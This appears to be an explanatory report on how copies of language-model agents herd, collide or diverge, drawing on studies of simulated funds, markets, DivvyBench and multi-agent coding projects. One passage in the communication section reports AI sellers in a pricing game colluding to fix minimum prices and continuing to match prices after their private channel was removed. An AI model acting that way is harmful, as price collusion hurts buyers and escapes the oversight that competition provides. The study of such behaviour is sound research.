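Similar choices become dangerous largely through feedback. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models wealth-management agents that follow the same steps using shared market data and risk models. Their combined orders move prices, which the agents then use in their next risk check. A fall in prices can therefore make the agents sell, which lowers prices further and triggers more selling. Shared risk rules can cause such a spiral without language models, so the question is whether language models make it more likely.

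Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, tested this in a simulated mutual fund. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them have to decide whether to redeem it now for a payment of 1 or stay. Staying pays

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *θ* is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and *W* is the number of other investors who redeem. Redemptions hurt the investors who stay because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay the ones who leave.

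When *θ* is 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do. An investor should stay if the others stay and redeem if they redeem. The same is true for any *θ* between 0.5 and about 0.77. Investors therefore gain by matching each other, and they can do so in two ways. They are all better off if everyone stays, but redeeming is safer.

The language-model investors were 30 separate runs of DeepSeek-R1 with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. The researchers compared them with 30 Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error which action pays more. When the best choice didn't depend on the other investors, all the investors of both kinds made it. In the range of *θ* where it did, the Q-learners all redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model investors split between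 redeeming and staying.

Anand and colleagues used another model to analyze the investors' written reasoning when *θ* was 0.55. Investors stayed if they predicted that the others would settle on the best outcome for everyone. They redeemed if they predicted that the others would play it safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or made no prediction.

In principle, copies at a temperature of zero should all give the same answer. The researchers attribute the differences to tiny numerical variations between runs, which were enough to switch the model from one reasonable argument to another. Different models similarly disagreed on the athlete question in Ballestero's experiment.

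This result suggests that copies don't always act as a herd. It doesn't show that language models are generally worse at coordinating than simple algorithms, because the Q-learners had practiced together for 500,000 rounds, while each language-model investor decided once. The experiment also used only one language model.

In another version, the fund paid out with probability *θ* and otherwise went bust, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learners often redeemed together, even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did, because after a few total losses from staying they rarely tried it again.

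The language-model investors coordinated much better when each saw only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. They all reasoned that investors would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, which theory puts at about 0.57. In one round, *θ* was 0.55 and the estimates were off by up to 0.05. Sixteen investors redeemed and 14 stayed, because they applied the same reasoning to different estimates. When the estimates were off by at most 0.01, redemptions switched sharply around the threshold, so a slight weakening of the fund could still make nearly everyone leave at once.

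Copies of the same model traded as a herd in simulated markets in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026). Each market had 15 agents based on small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. After a company announced that it would issue new shares, agents placed only buy orders in all-Mistral markets and only sell orders in all-Qwen markets. In markets with all three families, the orders were entirely one-sided in only four of 30 runs.

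The two experiments' results may differ because the agents had to judge different things. The fund investors had to guess what others would do, and the prompt gave them little information about this. The traders mainly had to interpret a piece of news, and agents based on the same model interpreted it the same way.

Using several models doesn't guarantee varied trades, because some models may rarely trade. When Li and Bandyopadhyay added an explanation to an announcement of layoffs, Mistral agents went from trading 14% of the time to 75%. They were a third of the agents, but their share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. The agents as a group went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders.

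The researchers then ran a larger test with six other announcements. Adding one favorable and one unfavorable comment to the same facts shifted an average of 21% of the trading decisions from some model families to others, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. A regulator who counted only the models in use could therefore overestimate how varied the trades would be.

Herding can also mean following other people's trades against one's own information. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic experiment on this kind of herding with language models. According to Li and Bandyopadhyay's summary, the models relied more on their private information than the human professionals in the original study did, and herded less. But agents that ignore one another can still all sell at once if they react to the news in the same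 way.

Better models may make this more likely. Li and Bandyopadhyay also describe a study by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models made more closely correlated trading decisions, much as the more accurate models in Kim's study shared more errors. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* describes the result as a level of risk that diversification can't remove. Likewise, under the formula for correlated estimates, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance remains however many models an investor consults.

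Training may contribute too. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) attribute the monoculture to preference optimization, a training stage that can also narrow a model's answers to open-ended questions. Monoculture is a problem for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because these markets depend on participants making independent errors.

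There is less evidence from real markets. Ballestero and colleagues cite a field study by Cao and colleagues, who found that access to generative AI led to monoculture in the cryptocurrency market. This seems to conflict with the varied beliefs in the mutual-fund experiment, but both results could be right if models tend to agree about public news and disagree about what other investors will do. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Meng and Chen in which the risk to the financial system grows faster than the share of investors using AI. Meng and Chen tested the model on the holdings that large investors report to US regulators.

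### What changes when differing pays?

Much of the evidence on shared errors concerns primary monoculture, because models gain nothing on an exam by answering differently from each other. Firms and traders often do gain by differing. Suppose the algorithm in the hiring example were no more accurate than a recruiter. If one firm used it, the other would hire the outstanding candidate 37.5% of the time with its own recruiter, but only about 25% of the time with the same algorithm. In the actual example, both firms use the algorithm because its greater accuracy outweighs the benefit of differing.

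How similar copies' answers are without a reward can be a poor guide to how similar they will be when the copies are rewarded for differing. An audit based on Ballestero's picking arm would have rated Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 about equally risky, although Claude's copies diverged far more than Gemma's when told to differ.

An audit can also make a group of models look safer than it is. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* describes an argument by Qiu and Han that AI traders with similar internal representations of the market can make varied predictions in calm times and much less varied ones in a crisis. Their argument concerns stress rather than a reward for differing, but it also implies that a useful test would have to recreate the conditions in which similar choices would do damage.

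A reward for differing helps most with collisions and duplicated work, where an agent can try to avoid popular answers. It helps much less with shared mistakes, because an agent can't deliberately avoid an error it doesn't recognize. On an exam, trying to differ would also mean giving up answers that are popular because they are right.

Ballestero and colleagues suggest that the tendency that makes language models good at matching each other's answers also creates "systemic fragility" wherever society benefits from varied choices. They infer this from an experiment that measured how often models named the same city, not financial losses. For this tendency to cause a market failure, the agents would have to keep making similar choices despite different instructions, portfolios and information, and their combined trades would have to be large enough to affect the market.

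Prices could also lead agents to make different choices. When many of them buy the same asset, it becomes more expensive, which gives the others a reason to buy something else. When many agents name Paris, no price rises to discourage the others. Li and Bandyopadhyay's agents had different goals and amounts of cash, yet those based on the same model all traded in the same direction after the share announcement. But prices in those markets could hardly move, so the experiment did not test whether a rising price would have stopped the buying.

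## How can copies be made to diverge?

The most reliable way to make copies diverge is to give each one its own part of the task, or its own number and a shared rule for using it. Personas, random choice and different models can also reduce collisions, but they tend to make it harder for agents to give the same answer when they need to. All of these methods introduce a difference between the agents, which can come from their environment or from the procedure they follow, as *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out.

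### Personas

A persona describes a person whom the model should imitate or act for. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) explains that adding a persona changes the prompt, unlike running the same prompt again. This may change the distribution of answers.

Ballestero and colleagues randomly chose 50 of their human participants and wrote a persona for each from their gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education. They then repeated the experiment with 14 models, telling each run that it was playing for one of these people. Each run of a model on a given question had a different persona, so no two copies had the same prompt. The copies' answers became more like people's, but people were still significantly better at differing. Across all pairs of models, personas made the models worse at matching and no better at differing.

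The personas may have helped so little because age and occupation have little to do with which obscure city a model names. A model could name Kyoto for both a young nurse and a retired accountant. If 40% of the personas lead to Kyoto and the rest all lead to different cities, two agents will agree about 16% of the time, however different their descriptions are.

Personas may work better when they differ more or when they bear directly on the choice. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that more varied sets of personas were associated with more varied answers in creative tasks. The herding study, based on a music experiment, gave each persona two favorite genres. However, *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) warns of "persona collapse", in which a population of agents is less varied than the people it represents. Researchers usually check one agent at a time, which can't reveal this.

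A persona could guarantee different answers if it listed the cities an agent may choose from, but it would then be an assigned part.

### Roles and a rule for using them

In the ball-collecting test, two agents have ten steps to clear eight balls from a table, and they can't exchange messages. They get a light ball only if exactly one of them reaches for it, and a heavy ball only if both reach for it in the same step. The test is part of DivvyBench, which Yuan and colleagues designed to see whether the same agents can both split targets and share them. In other versions, drones survey areas and robots search an apartment.

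The two prompts differ only in the line that calls one agent the Leader and the other the Follower. These labels don't assign any balls, so at a temperature of zero, the Leader and Follower failed every episode with light balls, as agents without labels did. After each collision, both switched to the same alternative.

Asking each agent to predict its partner's next move helped with splitting but hurt sharing. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split. Seeing the partner's earlier moves didn't help. If each agent expects the other to take red and so chooses blue, they make the same choice and both predictions are wrong.

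The table shows how many episodes copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed at a temperature of 0.7, with 150 episodes in each setting. Half of the targets in the mixed setting had to be shared.

| Method | Splitting | Sharing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Choosing what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Predicting the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

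Yuan and colleagues propose Theory of Scene, which replaces the prediction with instructions for dividing the work. Each agent first checks whether the roles already settle who does what. If they don't, it works out what each target requires. When a target needs everyone, all the agents take the first such target in the list. When targets can each be used by only one agent, the agents divide them by role. When the work is a chain of stages, each agent does the stage for its role.

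Suppose the list is red (heavy), orange (light) and purple (light). Red needs two agents, so both reach for it. Only light balls are then left, so the Leader takes orange, the first one left on the list, and the Follower takes purple. Neither agent has to guess the other's choice, because each can work out the whole division for itself. In a recorded episode with eight balls, the agents began by taking red together. Once the heavy balls were gone, the Leader reached for orange and the Follower for purple.

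The instructions don't say that the Leader goes first, so the agents have to infer it from the word. When the researchers called them A0 and A1 instead, success at splitting fell from 100% to 92.7% at a temperature of zero. Without any labels, success at splitting fell to 0.7%, while success at sharing stayed at 100%. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the unlabeled agents' success at splitting to only 11.3%.

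Those unlabeled agents would have done much better by choosing at random, which would complete about 98% of the splitting episodes. But they would waste about 30% of their steps, compared with 15% for Theory of Scene, and would complete fewer than one in 1,000 sharing episodes.

In the mixed setting, agents that took the heavy balls in list order and chose among the light ones at random would finish about 95% of the time without any labels. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing when to choose the same target and when to choose different ones. When Yuan and colleagues removed the instruction to work out what each target requires, success there fell from 99.3% to 18%.

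DivvyBench makes dividing the work fairly easy, because the prompt specifies which balls are light and which are heavy, and Theory of Scene gives the models the right response to each. The results show that models can follow a shared rule for dividing work, which is less impressive than inventing one.

### How far does the rule carry over?

Theory of Scene also worked with three other models, from Google, OpenAI and the Qwen family. Copies of each completed at least 98% of the splitting episodes, all of the sharing episodes and at least 96% of the mixed ones. The results were about as good when Qwen3.5-35B played with Google's Gemma 4 26B or with a smaller Qwen model. Success stayed close to 100% in teams of up to five copies. All these models are small enough to download and run, and Yuan's team did not test the largest commercial ones.

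Using different models without the rule helped less than one might expect from Ballestero's experiment, where it removed about two-thirds of the collisions. When Qwen3.5-35B reasoned plainly and played with Gemma, success at splitting rose only from 40.7% to 53.3%, possibly because a short list gives different models the same obvious place to start.

Giving copies of one model different instructions could work better, but the result depended on which copy got which instructions. When the Leader reasoned plainly and the Follower tried to predict the Leader, they completed 97.3% of the splitting episodes. When they swapped methods, they completed 74%. Perhaps it helps if the agent that adapts is the one whose title suggests it should.

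Showing the agents different lists had the largest effect. When one agent saw the targets in reverse order, success at splitting with plain reasoning rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, because each agent started at the top of its own list. For the same reason, success at sharing fell from 96.7% to zero. With Theory of Scene, agents still succeeded 99.3% of the time at splitting and 93.3% at sharing, often because they sorted the names alphabetically and used that order.

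Agents that share a rule risk all misapplying it at once. In another game, five agents harvest from a common pasture that holds up to 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the limit. They can take 10 each indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grows back to 100. Agents using Theory of Scene usually did this, but in half of the runs the pasture had collapsed by round 12. In the round when it collapsed, they divided the whole pasture by five instead of half of it, and took nearly everything.

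Hayler and colleagues instead propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text telling agents to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. In Cat & Dog, where copies had assumed conventions they didn't share, it led agents to remove the wall and take the safe 5 points. It also reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But it discouraged agents from forming useful conventions during play.

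This is a problem in DivvyBench, because any way of dividing identical balls is arbitrary. When Yuan's team tried the definition there, agents completed 57.3% of the splitting episodes and 66.7% of the sharing ones. Avoiding conventions makes sense when there is a safe alternative, but agents need a convention to divide things up.

### Dividing up a real project

Assigning parts is harder when nobody knows in advance what the parts are. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that no agent managed the others, and each usually picked the "next most obvious" problem.

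Carlini had each agent claim a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, so that they wouldn't all pick the same one. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software forced the second to choose another. Dividing the work was easy while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile.

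The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was effectively one giant test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 agents didn't help. Having agents claim tasks couldn't solve this, because there were no separate tasks to claim until someone had found the separate bugs.

Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel. A new test program compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again, narrowing down the cause. If one file among 64 was faulty, the agent could find it in six builds by halving the candidates each time.

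Since the agents tested different files, they found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. If each agent tested a random tenth of the kernel, any two agents would both test a particular faulty file only 1% of the time. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the project still needed a separate search for such pairs.

Carlini also used randomness in the quick tests, with each agent running a random 1% or 10% of them. An agent's sample stayed the same, so it could tell when an edit had broken something, but samples differed between agents, so together they covered more. Each agent thus had its own source of variety and didn't have to choose at random itself. This is an account of one project, with no controlled comparison, but the change did get the agents working on different bugs.

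Claiming tasks also doesn't prevent all duplicate work, because an agent can claim a task that another has already finished. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) simulated this with 32 agents that were simple programs rather than language models, so the exact figures may not hold for language models.

| Method | Completed work that was duplicated | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
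| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Claiming tasks | 64% | 3.84 |
| Claiming tasks and recording finished ones | 0% | 8.00 |

Even when agents don't duplicate work, their parts have to fit together. On one benchmark in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), having agents write different files at the same time cost 60% more than writing them in sequence, and raised the share of tests passed by only 3.2%. The agents often made incompatible assumptions about how the files would connect. Giving closely related files to the same agent worked better.

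### What communication adds

Agents don't always diverge, even when they can talk to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of agents had to work together while each created something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

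In an early version of another experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a branch of the code. At least 35% of the pairs of agents therefore chose matching names. A forum can't prevent such collisions if the agents all act before reading it.

A forum may be more useful over a longer period. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview an identical prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The copies found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient.

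Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the methods complemented each other. The group also developed its own tools and specialties. The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the forum, because it didn't include a group with the same freedom but without a forum.

Messages seem to help more with matching than with differing. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested models in networks where each agent could send messages to its neighbors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a perfect 1.00 when the agents had to agree on an answer, but 0.58 when neighbors had to choose different colors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on colors, at 0.62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 0.96 at electing a leader, so a group could perhaps do better on colors by electing a leader to assign them.

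In *CooperBench* (2026), messages helped coding agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't make them more likely to complete their tasks. To succeed, they also had to understand what their partners were building. Some agents avoid conflict by hardly working together. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, while copies of Sonnet 5 shared code and still combined most of their work. Telling the agents which kinds of team to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

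Communication can also help agents match at other people's expense. When Anthropic gave competing sellers in a pricing game a private channel, the sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Removing the channel didn't stop them, because they could still match one another's prices on a public list.

### Choosing a method when agents must both match and differ

Suppose that two copies are going to write a program together. They have to use the same one of ten file formats and start on different ones of ten parts. Suppose also that, without help, copies match and differ as often as they did on average in Ballestero's experiment, and that the same goes for pairs of different models. If the two choices are independent, their chances are:

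| Method | Same format | Different parts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies without help | 72% | 73% | 53% |
| Two different models | 53% | 91% | 48% |
| Copies that choose both at random | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Copies that choose only the part at random | 72% | 90% | 65% |
| Copies with assigned parts | 72% | 100% | 72% |
| Copies with assigned parts, where one tells the other the format | 100% | 100% | 100% |

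Using two different models loses slightly more on the format than it gains on the parts. Random choice helps only if the copies still choose the format by their shared habits. To choose evenly, they would also need random numbers from an outside source or a method such as a written seed.

Assigning parts matters more in a larger team. Five copies choosing at random among ten parts would all pick different ones only 30% of the time, while assigning the parts would guarantee it. Whoever sets up the task can also specify the format with one line in the prompt. If nobody knows the best format, one copy can choose it and tell the others. If 5% of messages between two copies were lost, and the copies then used their usual favorites, they would still use the same format nearly 99% of the time.

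Fixed assignments work less well if agents might crash or new parts might appear, because some parts could be left without an owner. A shared list of claimed and finished parts would deal with this, and each agent could use a random number to choose which unclaimed part to try first. The different model would be more useful for checking the finished program, since copies of the model that wrote it may all miss the same bugs.
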